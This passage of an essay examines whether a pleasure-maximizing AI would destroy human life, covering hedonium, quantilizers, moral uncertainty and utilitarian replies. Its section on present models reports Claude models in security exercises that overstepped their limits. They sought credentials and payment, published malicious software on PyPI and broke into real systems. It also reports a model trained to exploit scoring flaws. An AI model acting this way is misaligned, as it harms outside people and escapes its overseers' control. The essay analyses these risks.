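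Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is safe, that the agent can attain one in a million, and that the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. Then D is about 2.3 and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect real figures to be far higher, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

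How much this result should worry us depends on how well machines can generalize. The main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People can usually generalize better than that, so the true minimum could be much lower. Hedonists would object to the earlier assumption that what people want is too complex to write down, because if only pleasure matters, the correct objective is short once someone has defined pleasure.

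### Choices inside the theory

Agreeing that only well-being matters would still leave a lot to decide. Shulman and colleagues call these decisions "free variables" in *Which consequentialism?*. Hedonists must decide how much each experience is worth. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the paper, people who value satisfied preferences disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it must actually be satisfied or only feel satisfied to the person. Both groups must also choose between adding up everyone's well-being and averaging it.

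These choices make little difference to most human decisions, because for a fixed number of people, whatever raises the total also raises the average. But a strong optimizer can change how many beings exist. A machine that maximized total pleasure might build as many devices as it could. One that maximized average pleasure could do equally well with a single device at the highest attainable level of pleasure, as long as nobody less happy existed to lower the average. Neither machine would keep Ana as she is. A machine that aimed to make people feel that their preferences had come true could deceive them.

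Shulman and colleagues concluded that designers should not program an explicit moral theory into a machine, partly because philosophical debate alone seems unlikely to settle on one. They were also wary of letting machines learn morality from examples, and recommended drawing on moral psychology. Their argument locates the danger partly in the theory and partly in the strength of optimization. A theory that leaves choices open is tolerable while people apply it, because they stay close to familiar options, but a strong optimizer makes each choice decisive.

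In a 2022 essay on effective altruism, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that maximizing something means putting everything else aside for its sake, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have picked the right thing. Even a hedonist has reason to take this warning seriously if they are only fairly confident in the theory. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists mostly avoid the danger because they are more moderate in practice than the idea of maximizing suggests. A machine would have no such moderation unless its designers supplied it.

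### One maximizer, four objectives

A maximizer need not spend everything on one good. Suppose a machine can produce two goods, pleasure and friendship, and pleasure is ten times cheaper. If it spends a fraction *x* of its budget on pleasure, it gets 10x units of pleasure and 1 − x units of friendship. If it maximizes the plain sum,

10x + (1 − x) = 1 + 9x

the best choice is x = 1, and friendship gets nothing. If it maximizes the sum of the square roots,

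√(10x) + √(1 − x)

the best choice is x = 10/11. Pleasure still gets most of the budget because it is cheap, but the first few units of friendship add more to the score than the last few units of pleasure would. Two other objectives favor friendship more:

| What the machine maximizes | Share for pleasure | Share for friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | All | None |
| Sum of their square roots | 10/11 | 1/11 |
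| Sum of their logarithms | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Whichever of the two is smaller | 1/11 | 10/11 |

The machine is equally powerful in every row and always picks the highest-scoring option, so strength alone doesn't explain the danger. The plain sum is dangerous because it places no limit on replacing goods that take many resources to produce with goods that take few.

The remedy works only for goods on the list. If the designers also care about knowledge but forget to include it, the machine will devote no resources to knowledge for its own sake, whichever row they choose. A square root also gives a good only weak protection when another good takes far fewer resources to produce. If the machine could produce a unit of pleasure with a millionth of the resources needed for a unit of friendship, friendship's share of the resources would fall to about one part in a million.

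Hedonists cannot use the remedy without giving up hedonism. They could have the machine maximize the square root of total pleasure, but the outcome with the highest total also has the highest square root, so a machine that was certain of the results would build the same hedonium. The change would affect only gambles. Suppose the machine had to choose between 100 units of pleasure for certain and an even chance of 300 or nothing. If it maximized expected pleasure, it would gamble, since the gamble's expected value is 150. If it maximized the expected square root, it would take the certain 100, since the square root of 100 is 10 and the gamble's expected square root is about 8.7. It might therefore be less willing to risk a conflict with people who could stop it. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that this kind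 of caution is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

### Choosing a good action without choosing the best

Designers could instead change how the machine chooses its actions. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a limited amount of optimization does better than none, even when the objective contains very little information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed one way to limit optimization, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

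A quantilizer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from these at random according to their weights. When *q* = 1, it acts like the people it imitates. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action in the collection.

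Suppose an ordinary adviser would suggest electrodes for Ana once in a billion times. A maximizer that considered the idea would choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in ten million times, because keeping only the best hundredth of actions can make any one of them at most a hundred times more likely. The same reasoning limits harm in general. If γ(a) is the ordinary probability of action *a*, and c(a) is the harm it does, then

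expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a) c(a)

The designers need only believe that they could tolerate 1/q times as much harm as ordinary behavior causes, and do not need to know which actions are harmful. Taylor showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

A quantilizer also has an advantage over an agent that merely aims for enough, which might build a maximizer because that would be an effective way to reach its target. People rarely do anything like that, so a quantilizer rarely would either.

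But a quantilizer lacks most of what makes a superintelligence useful. If hardly anyone would think of the experiment that leads to a cure for cancer, a quantilizer will hardly ever choose it. Small risks also accumulate. If one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause a disaster once in every 10,000 choices. After 10,000 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63 percent. MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions often have extremely high or low expected utility.

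A trustworthy collection of actions is also hard to obtain. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where trusted heaps come from. Developers of language models use a similar method when they penalize a model for moving too far from an earlier version that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows mathematically why this may not be enough. A careful imitator is unsure what the person would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. An agent can choose one of those actions while staying fairly close to the imitator. The Forethought discussion notes that how to train a quantilizer in practice is also an open problem.

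A hedonistic utilitarian could accept quantilizing as a decision procedure, because if the programmers might have defined pleasure wrongly, a machine that stays close to ordinary behavior is less likely to fill the universe with something that feels nothing. But a utilitarian could not accept it as a criterion of rightness, because a quantilizer by design passes over the best action it has identified. The formula also protects Ana only if replacing her counts as harm. A utilitarian who was confident in the measure of pleasure would count hedonium as an enormous benefit and would want *q* to be as small as possible.

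### How far present AI models maximize

These arguments concern an idealized agent, and today's models fit the description only in part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model is not an optimizer until developers train it to act like one. They tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave several models from 2025 the same questions and programming tasks at least 30 times each, and measured how much of the error came from variation between attempts:

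error-incoherence = variance / total error

A score of 0 means that a model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means that its mistakes follow no pattern. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their mistakes became. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

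But a model that behaves inconsistently between attempts can still be persistent within one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data called a flag. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours.

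Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to open an email account, which required a phone number, so it tried to buy one with cryptocurrency or with credentials for payment services. When that failed, it found a free email service and published malicious software in PyPI, a public collection of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous.

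Money, accounts and credentials are useful for almost any goal, and a strong maximizer would seek them too. Anthropic calls the behavior reckless but found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The other models were easier to stop. An internal research model ended its attack when it realized that the target was real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that it lacked authorization.

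The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw related behavior in an exercise where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The behavior varied between runs, much as Hägele and colleagues would predict, but it could still be harmful when it occurred.

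Training seems to make a large difference. In Anthropic's simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Claude Opus 5. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model in ways that encouraged it to exploit flaws in its scoring. In another simulation, that model attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This suggests that rewarding a model for raising its score by any available method can make it behave more like the maximizer that people fear.

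None of these models had total pleasure as a goal. Their task also ended when they found the flag, while a machine that maximizes pleasure can always use more resources to add to the total.

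## How utilitarians reply

Some utilitarians think the best thing that could happen would be for a machine to pursue total pleasure as persistently as Anthropic's models pursued their flag, and to succeed. Others agree that nobody should build such a machine. They either give utilitarian reasons for refusing or change the theory so that it no longer favors hedonium.

### Accepting the hedonium universe

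The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has welcomed the idea of blissful robots on every star, comes close to accepting hedonium outright. In *Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (1998), he says he knows of no conclusive argument for the theory but believes it best explains the moral judgments that survive careful reflection. He accepts consequences that many people would treat as refutations. Suppose torturing one person removed a million units of pleasure but somehow gave two million very happy people one extra unit each, too little for them to notice. The theory would require the torture. Tännsjö calls this the "ultra repugnant conclusion" and argues that hedonists can accept it.

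Tännsjö's defense of the Repugnant Conclusion depends on explaining away the intuitions against it. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (Tännsjö 2020) recommends "cognitive psychotherapy", which means learning where an intuition came from and seeing whether we still have it. The intuition may disappear, or it may remain but lose its value as evidence, just as a stick in water still looks bent when we know it is straight. Most people prefer Parfit's small world of excellent lives to Z, his enormous world of lives barely worth living. Tännsjö suspects that they cannot imagine the numbers and that they are asking which world they would like to live in, which is irrelevant. He suggests that their preference may fade if they picture the small world as a last generation that uses up the Earth's resources, and Z as millions of further years of modest lives.

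He also has a positive argument, which reaches Z by small steps. With invented figures, the first steps might look like this:

| Stage | Population and happiness per person | Total, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 |
| Make everyone happier and add new people | 10 billion at 101, 10 billion at 50 | 1,510 |
| Even out the difference | 20 billion at 76 | 1,520 |

Adding the new people harms nobody, and they are glad to exist. Evening things out then takes 25 units from each of the better off and gives 26 to each of the worse off. Each step looks like an improvement, but repeating the steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If any being that feels can be added, the result could be a universe of faint pleasures, which is one form hedonium might take.

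But nobody dies in this sequence. The original people only become less happy, so the argument supports adding beings and sharing with them, not replacing Ana. Debunking the intuition against Z also proves less than a hedonist needs. Tännsjö admits that when this intuition fades, no intuition in favor of Z replaces it.

One of Tännsjö's own examples counts against hedonium. He imagines ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and gain 1,000 units of happiness each over their lives. He compares them with a far larger number of ordinary people who sleep for a third of their lives, are anxious or grieving for another third, and end up with one unit each. He doubts that anyone will find it obvious that the whales' world is better. But part of our sympathy for the human world surely comes from its music, friendship and love. Hedonium, like the whales' world, would have little besides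 contentment.

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette relies less on imagined populations and argues, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, that pleasure is good in itself by definition. She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in conscious experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to one that can only be described as "good". On this view, we learn what goodness is by feeling it. People often judge an imagined situation by how they feel when they think about it, but Rawlette holds that its value depends on the feelings of those in it. If so, our recoil from hedonium would not be evidence of how good or bad it is.

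Rawlette tests her definition by looking for statements that make no sense. Someone who sincerely said that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way would probably mean something else by "pleasant". That seems right, but "knowledge is good in itself" makes sense even to people who think it false. If "good in itself" meant "pleasant", that sentence should sound as confused as the claim about pleasant feelings. So the test supports the claim that pleasure is good, but not the claim that nothing else is, and accepting hedonium requires both.

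### Valuing hedonium and building it

A person can think that hedonium would be the best outcome without wanting anyone to make it. Tännsjö assumes that we ought to produce the better of two worlds if we can do so without killing innocent beings, breaking promises or violating some other constraint. His own theory contains no such constraints. In a thought experiment in the 1998 book, he accepts that killing a sleeping man would be right if the killer created someone else with at least as good a life. But he wants a strict ban on murder in the real world, because people strongly wish to go on living and would be miserable if others were free to kill them.

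*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges people to help bring about a "shockwave" of self-copying probes traveling at nearly the speed of light. It argues that the possible pleasure is so great that even slightly raising the odds of this outcome would do more good than almost anything else. The proposal would spare every solar system that contains life, partly to calm people's fears and partly in case something besides pleasure matters, but a machine with total pleasure as its only goal would not hedge in this way.

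Commenters were wary even of this version. One preferred to use the matter for art, culture and diverse conscious beings. Another thought humanity should first reflect for a long time on whether hedonium is the right goal, since delay would do little harm compared with a moral mistake on that scale. A third said that even committed advocates of hedonium should work on human survival and spaceflight for now.

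The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks worries about people who would risk human extinction even though they would not choose it. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he imagines that the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. A utilitarian at an AI company who thought this decision would sacrifice an enormous amount of future well-being might be tempted to release AIs that could take control. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and being comfortable with an idea is very different from acting on it.

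In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum thread about the essay, one commenter replied that utilitarians can have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs might not feel anything, might suffer more than they enjoy, or might fail to create a good future. The commenter also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes a conclusion it leads to, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

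### Indirect utilitarianism

These reasons for caution belong to an old utilitarian tradition. Henry Sidgwick separated the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. R. M. Hare distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, where people follow firm principles, from a critical level, where they choose those principles for their consequences. Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who wants to do the most good but does not always deliberate about how to do it.

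Tännsjö uses both Hare's and Railton's ideas, and adds that someone who does the wrong thing because they have the best character for a person to have is not to blame. On this view, a laboratory with a firm rule against building pleasure maximizers might pass up an enormous good and still deserve praise for having the rule.

The case for such a rule starts from how little practical guidance the theory gives. Rosenqvist compares telling someone to maximize pleasure in response to climate change with a professor telling a student to write a better paper. A hedonist who built the maximizer would be guessing about what pleasure is and how to measure it. Other people would probably resist, perhaps violently, and a war would cause great suffering. The choice might also be permanent, because a strong maximizer would stop anyone from correcting its goal. A mistake about whether faint pleasures can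 outweigh intense ones would then last as long as the universe could support beings that feel.

Critics can answer with Hare's own "archangel", an imagined being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would not need the intuitive level. A reliable superintelligence would be much like the archangel, so most of the reasons for caution would disappear once it existed.

An example with invented values shows how much the indirect reply can support. In it, an ordinary human future is worth 1, a hedonium universe 1,000, and a universe without feeling 0.

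| Plan | Chance of hedonium | Result if the plan fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build the machine | 0 | An ordinary human future | 1 |
| Build it now | 0.5 | Nothing feels anything | 500 |
| Wait for a better design | 0.9 | Nothing feels anything | 900 |

The hedonist should wait, even if the delay reduces the value by 1 percent, from 900 to 891. But the gap between waiting and never building is much larger. Suppose the design improves until it has a 99.5 percent chance of success, and another delay would raise this to 99.9 percent but reduce the value by another 1 percent. Building at once would then be worth 995, and waiting about 989.

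Whether a hedonist should build the machine depends partly on how bad a failure could be. Suppose success is worth 1,000, never building the machine is worth 1, and a failed machine would fill the universe with pain worth −1,000. A design with an even chance of success would then have an expected value of 0, so never building it would be better, but any chance above 50.05 percent would favor building. The risk of error therefore gives a hedonist a strong reason to be patient but only a weak reason to give up the project for good.

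The best answer to the critic is that fallible people have to decide when the machine has become reliable. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might pass every test until nobody could switch it off, so a hedonist should be slow to believe that it is reliable. This could justify a very long delay, but not a permanent ban unless good evidence of reliability cannot be obtained.

A utilitarian might also avoid programming any moral theory into an AI. The utilitarian writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about philosophy and change their values as they learn, once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This reduces the danger of making one programmer's definition of pleasure permanent. It would not protect Ana if the AIs concluded that hedonism was true and had the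 power to act on it.

### When the machine has the wrong target

A machine that maximizes smiles or a number in its own memory does not follow hedonistic utilitarianism. If such a machine destroys everything we value, it also destroys everything a hedonist values, so its failure is not evidence against hedonism. This reply works very well for some of the feared outcomes but not at all for others.

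| Outcome | A failure by the hedonist's own standard? |
|---|---|
| Everyone's face is paralyzed in a smile | Yes |
| Microscopic smiley faces cover the galaxy | Yes |
| Tiny programs hold their reward counters at the maximum | Yes, if they feel nothing |
| Electrodes make people crave more current | Yes, if they produce wanting without liking |
| Electrodes keep everyone in real bliss | No, unless more pleasure was attainable |
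| Hedonium replaces all living things | No |
| Ten happier digital minds replace each human | No |
| A machine kills everyone because every life contains more pain than pleasure | No |

Bostrom considers telling a superintelligence to work out what is morally right and then do it. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, he says that if the AI found hedonistic utilitarianism to be true, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, and that we would all probably die. The problem in this case could not be that the AI had the wrong target, since it would be doing what is morally right.

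One commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* gave a practical version of the wrong-target reply, arguing that even people who want flourishing AIs to succeed us must first solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's well-being. Another objected that a misaligned machine might be very good at maximizing its own well-being and still wipe us out. The first used "misaligned" to describe a machine that ignores the goal its makers chose, while the second used it to describe one that achieves that goal in a way its makers would hate.

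Anyone who blames the target also has to supply a better one. Tännsjö proposes a unit of pleasure smaller than any difference a person can notice directly. Suppose Ana cannot tell experience A from B, or B from C, but finds C more pleasant than A. Then B must differ from A or C by an amount too small for her to notice directly, which she can detect only by comparing A with C. Tännsjö conjectures that comparisons could in principle reveal every such difference, but concedes that nobody can test this. The unit may be philosophically sound, but a programmer could not yet use it to build a pleasure detector.

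### Changing what counts as good

Utilitarians who dislike hedonium can keep the goal of doing the most good and give up the claim that only pleasure is good. They might count satisfied preferences as good. A person could then benefit from the success of a project she never hears about again, so her feelings alone would no longer determine how well her life goes. But a powerful optimizer could still rewire her preferences, as Muehlhauser and Helm warned.

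Designers could block this by counting only the preferences people have now, or would have if well informed. Tännsjö objects that few preference utilitarians count every actual preference, and that each correction tends to turn the view into hedonism or a list of objective goods. For instance, preference utilitarians who ignore the craving of Silverstein's smokers seem to be judging by enjoyment or health. Tännsjö also finds it odd to say that we should choose something because we prefer it, but natural to say that we should choose it because it would make us happy. A preference utilitarian could answer that many parents want their children to do well for the children's sake, not for the parents' own happiness.

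Another option is to count friendship, knowledge and achievement as good in themselves. This makes the theory much more complicated, because someone has to decide how to weigh friendship against knowledge. An optimizer would also look for whatever met the definition of these goods with the fewest resources. It might build pairs of tiny minds devoted to each other that do nothing else, or minds that know only the digits of pi. If the designers required every life to contain all the goods, it could build the smallest life that met the requirement. A new theory of the good may therefore change only what the optimizer fills the universe with.

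A smaller change, already suggested for the butterfly loops, is to count pleasure only when it forms part of a life. This gives up the claim that pleasure is equally good wherever it occurs. It would rule out endless copies of a single moment, but not very simple lives. O'Brien notes in *Totalism, Animals and the Repugnant Conclusion* that species differ in how efficiently they turn resources into welfare, and that maximizing the total without favoring our own species means finding the most efficient one. Suppose the resources that give one person 50 units of pleasure a year could support 100 small animals with one unit each. The animals live whole lives, so their pleasure still counts, and their total is twice as high.

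Hendrycks wants to drop impartiality. The AI Frontiers essay recommends Eigenism, a theory in which each individual gives more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. If wᵢ is the weight of being *i* and Hᵢ is its well-being, the total becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ Hᵢ

Ten of Hong's super-beneficiaries together produce 1,000 times as much well-being as Ana from the same resources. Replacing her with them would therefore lower the weighted total only if she had more than 1,000 times the weight of each of them. Even then, the weights would only protect her from being replaced. If well-being meant pleasure, a machine that gave Ana the most weight would still give her electrodes, and would do so before giving them to anyone else.

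A commenter in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* asked whether Eigenism would justify sexism and racism, since people may feel closer to those of their own sex or race. The commenter added that the paper that sets out the theory gives a family dog about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism, but it is hard to see how weights based on connection could reliably avoid such results.

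### Gradients of bliss

The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, offers a more attractive picture of a very happy future. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he imagines minds whose mood still rises and falls, but whose worst moments are better than our best. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, he suggests that AI could make such a civilization possible later this century instead of centuries or millennia from now.

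Suppose Ana's mood now varies between −5 and 5, and engineers raise it to between 95 and 105. She might feel 103 when she visits Clara and 96 in a traffic jam. She would still have a reason to avoid the jam, because adding the same amount *c* to two levels of pleasure leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(p₁ + c) − (p₂ + c) = p₁ − p₂

Pearce calls these differences "information-sensitive" because a mind can still use them to judge what is going well or badly. Constant bliss would not provide that information, and he thinks it is incompatible with intelligence and critical insight. Minds whose bliss varied could look after themselves and the universe around them, while evolution would presumably weed out creatures that spent every hour in ecstasy.

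Gradients also seem to preserve more of the person. Ana would keep most of her memories, values and preferences, whereas few people can identify with a lump of uniform bliss. But Pearce is not sure this matters. He says people who lose their sense of self during an orgasm rarely complain that it lasts too long, and asks whether anyone should want a far greater ecstasy to stop.

His picture answers several complaints about hedonium, since people would go on thinking, choosing and caring about one another. The trouble is that uniform bliss scores higher. If Ana's mood averages 100 and could stay at 105, a machine that maximizes total pleasure would hold it there. The machine would still need some alert minds, or alert machinery that feels nothing, to keep everything running. But if one joule in a thousand went to minds with gradients and the rest to equally costly minds at a constant 105, the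 average would be

0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 105 = 104.995

which is still far above 100. Minds that did not need to think would probably take less energy as well, which would widen the gap.

Pearce acknowledges that classical utilitarianism seems to commit its followers in the end to converting all accessible matter, including people and animals, into utilitronium, though he thinks they should work toward gradients for the foreseeable future. He is a negative utilitarian himself, so he would have no further duties once intelligent beings had abolished suffering, and would not have to replace gradients with something more intense. He therefore suggests that classical utilitarianism may be the greater long-term threat to intelligent life, although people usually worry more about the negative kind. He also floats a compromise that would leave our part of the universe to minds with gradients and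 turn the rest into utilitronium.

### Which step each reply rejects

The argument against building the machine has three premises: (1) a strong optimizer gets close to the state that scores highest on its objective, (2) the state with the most pleasure contains few or no lives like ours, and (3) that state would be a catastrophe.

| Reply | Premise it rejects | Does it accept that nobody should build the machine? |
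|---|---|---|
| Hedonium would be best | 3 | Only if there is some separate reason not to build it |
| The true criterion is a poor decision procedure | Usually 3 | Yes, while the risk of error is high |
| The machine has the wrong target | None, if the machine measures pleasure correctly | It leaves this open |
| Something besides pleasure is good | None, but it denies that 2 holds for its new objective | Yes, when the goal is total pleasure |
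| Gradients of bliss | 2, if uniform bliss is impossible or cannot last | Yes, if uniform bliss would score higher |

None of these replies rejects premise 1, because it concerns what strong optimizers do and not what is good.

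## Moral uncertainty and dividing resources between moral views

Few people who find hedonistic utilitarianism attractive are certain of it. A designer might give it a 30 percent chance of being true and split the rest among theories on which knowledge, friendship or human survival matter for their own sake. This moral uncertainty would remain even if the designer knew exactly what a machine would do. The most widely defended method for choosing under moral uncertainty can recommend devoting all future resources to hedonism. Yet there seems to be good reason to devote only some of them, because nearly everything of value may be lost if the machine maximizes total pleasure and hedonism is false.

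### Weighting theories by credence

A person's credence in a theory is how probable they think it is. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option, expressed as a number. If Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of action *a* on that theory, then

expected choiceworthiness of a = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(a)

and the method is to choose the action with the highest total. It treats moral theories as people ordinarily treat gambles. Someone locks their bicycle although it would probably be safe unlocked, because turning a key costs much less than a new bicycle.

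MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the method against two simpler ones. The first is to follow whichever theory seems most probable. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result depends on how finely a person divides up theories. If someone has 10 percent credence in egoism and 9 percent in each of ten versions of utilitarianism, egoism is the most probable single theory, even though utilitarianism has 90 percent overall. The second is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, which ignores how much is at stake. Neither method hedges, so a designer who was 51 percent sure of hedonism would build only hedonium.

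Expected choiceworthiness is sensitive to the stakes, but it can be too sensitive. Suppose the designer has only 1 percent credence in total hedonism, but a hedonium universe is worth a million on that theory, while a human future is worth 1 on every other theory.

| | Hedonium universe | Human future |
|---|---|---|
| Total hedonism, credence 0.01 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 | about 0 |
| Everything else, credence 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |

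The designer is 99 percent sure that the hedonium universe is worthless, yet the method rates it about 10,000 times as highly as the alternative. The method would keep recommending it until the designer's credence that it has value fell to about one in a million. Ordinary insurance has a small premium, but here the designer gives up the whole human future to insure against a 1 percent chance that the hedonium universe has value.

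### Why large populations favor the total view

The million in that example is invented, but Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that very large ratios can arise from fairly ordinary assumptions. They compare the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, with rivals such as the average view and views that count only people who already exist. They consider three choices: adding one person whose life is good but below average, reducing the risk of extinction, and settling other planets. In each case, the ratio of the stakes on the total view to the stakes on the rivals that oppose it rises without limit as the population grows. So if someone has any credence above zero in the total view, the method will favor the option that view recommends once the population is large enough.

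Greaves and Ord also work out whether realistic populations are that large. Suppose the present generation could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. If humanity can otherwise expect another million years, with seven billion people in each century, the total view favors the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. For settling 100,000 planets, they calculate a ratio of 100 million, on assumptions they consider fairly conservative.

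The strict result is slightly different, because a critical-level theory, on which a life adds value only above some threshold, also has unlimited stakes. Someone with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a theory with threshold α should choose as if they had 50 percent credence in a theory with threshold α/5. If the machine planned a universe of hedonium with only very faint pleasures, each mind might fall below this combined threshold, and the method would then count against the plan as strongly as it otherwise counts in favor. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views, which treat bad lives as mattering more than good ones, also have unlimited stakes, so worries about suffering might determine the decision instead.

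A person can also hold the total view without being a hedonist, by counting friendship as part of well-being. The hedonist and non-hedonist versions both have enormous stakes, so the method would compare how much value a joule could produce under each. That comparison probably favors hedonium, since bliss alone should take fewer resources than bliss with friendship.

Some people would take all this as proof that the method is wrong. Greaves and Ord agree that a minute credence in a theory on which setting cats on fire is wonderful should not determine how anyone lives. They think their own cases are more like insuring a house, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the total view, and because the method overrides only mild preferences in these cases, such as a reluctance to pay for spaceships. Hedonium meets the first condition but not the second, since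 replacing humanity would be a catastrophe on most other theories. Greaves and Ord's defense therefore gives less support to a hedonium universe than to space settlement.

### Putting theories on a common scale

These ratios all assume that the theories measure value in the same unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people with a well-being of 50 each and sixteen people with 25 each. The small group is better by 25 on the average view and the large group is better by 200 on the total view, so with equal credence in each view the large group seems to win. But multiplying every number in the average view by a million reverses this result without changing how that view ranks the groups.

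One remedy is to match theories where they agree. The total view and a view that counts only existing people both count benefits to existing people, so such a benefit can be given the same value on both views. Greaves and Ord got their ratios of 99 and 100 million this way, so matching does nothing to stop the theory with the largest stakes from dominating the decision. Another remedy is to rescale each theory's numbers to have the same range, say from 0 to 1, or the same variance. No theory can then gain influence just because its numbers are bigger, and swamping becomes considerably harder.

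Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built equal variance into a learning agent. They tested it on a small grid where a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. One theory counts all harm, and the other counts only harm that the agent causes. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it toward two people, or do nothing:

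| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Harm the agent causes | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it is a reasonable compromise when many people are on the track. The agent with equal variance chose it when its credences in the two theories were fairly close. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried giving each theory a budget of votes and training a program to spend them. That agent almost never compromised, because the program for the more probable theory could spend its whole budget on its favorite option. In a single decision, it also ignored how many people were on the track.

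A different fault of equal variance is that options nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button worth −300 on the first theory and −10 on the second. The agent never pressed it, but often stopped diverting the trolley. For a simplified calculation, suppose diverting kills one person, doing nothing kills five, and the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4. Without the button, equal variance makes the gap between the two options the same size on both theories, so diverting wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding the button shrinks the gap to 4/140 on the first theory, because the standard deviation of its scores is now 140, but only to 1/4.5 on the second. The weighted votes are then about 0.02 for diverting and 0.09 for doing nothing.

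The same thing could happen with hedonium. If a universe of pain as bad as hedonium is good were added to the options, a scale from 0 to 1 would have to cover both. Hedonism's support for hedonium over a human future would then fall by about half, even though nobody had proposed building the universe of pain. Scaling over every possible option would avoid this, but Greaves and Ord point out that a list of every possible option is hard to define.

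### The Milky Way reserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a compromise for a case where an AI finds that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and would otherwise turn everything it can reach into hedonium. In the passage Häggström quotes, the AI could convert the whole accessible universe except for a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, while in ours humans and animals could flourish for billions of years and eventually become "beatific posthuman spirits."

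Bostrom argues that this would be nearly as great a good "in fractional terms", and says he would be inclined to prefer it. He admits that preferring it means not putting moral permissibility above everything else, but thinks it is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

Häggström denies this. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the machine's code and choosing between the two plans. If the other galaxies contain H₀ of pleasure either way, and our galaxy would contain *h* as hedonium or *m* as a preserve, the preserve costs

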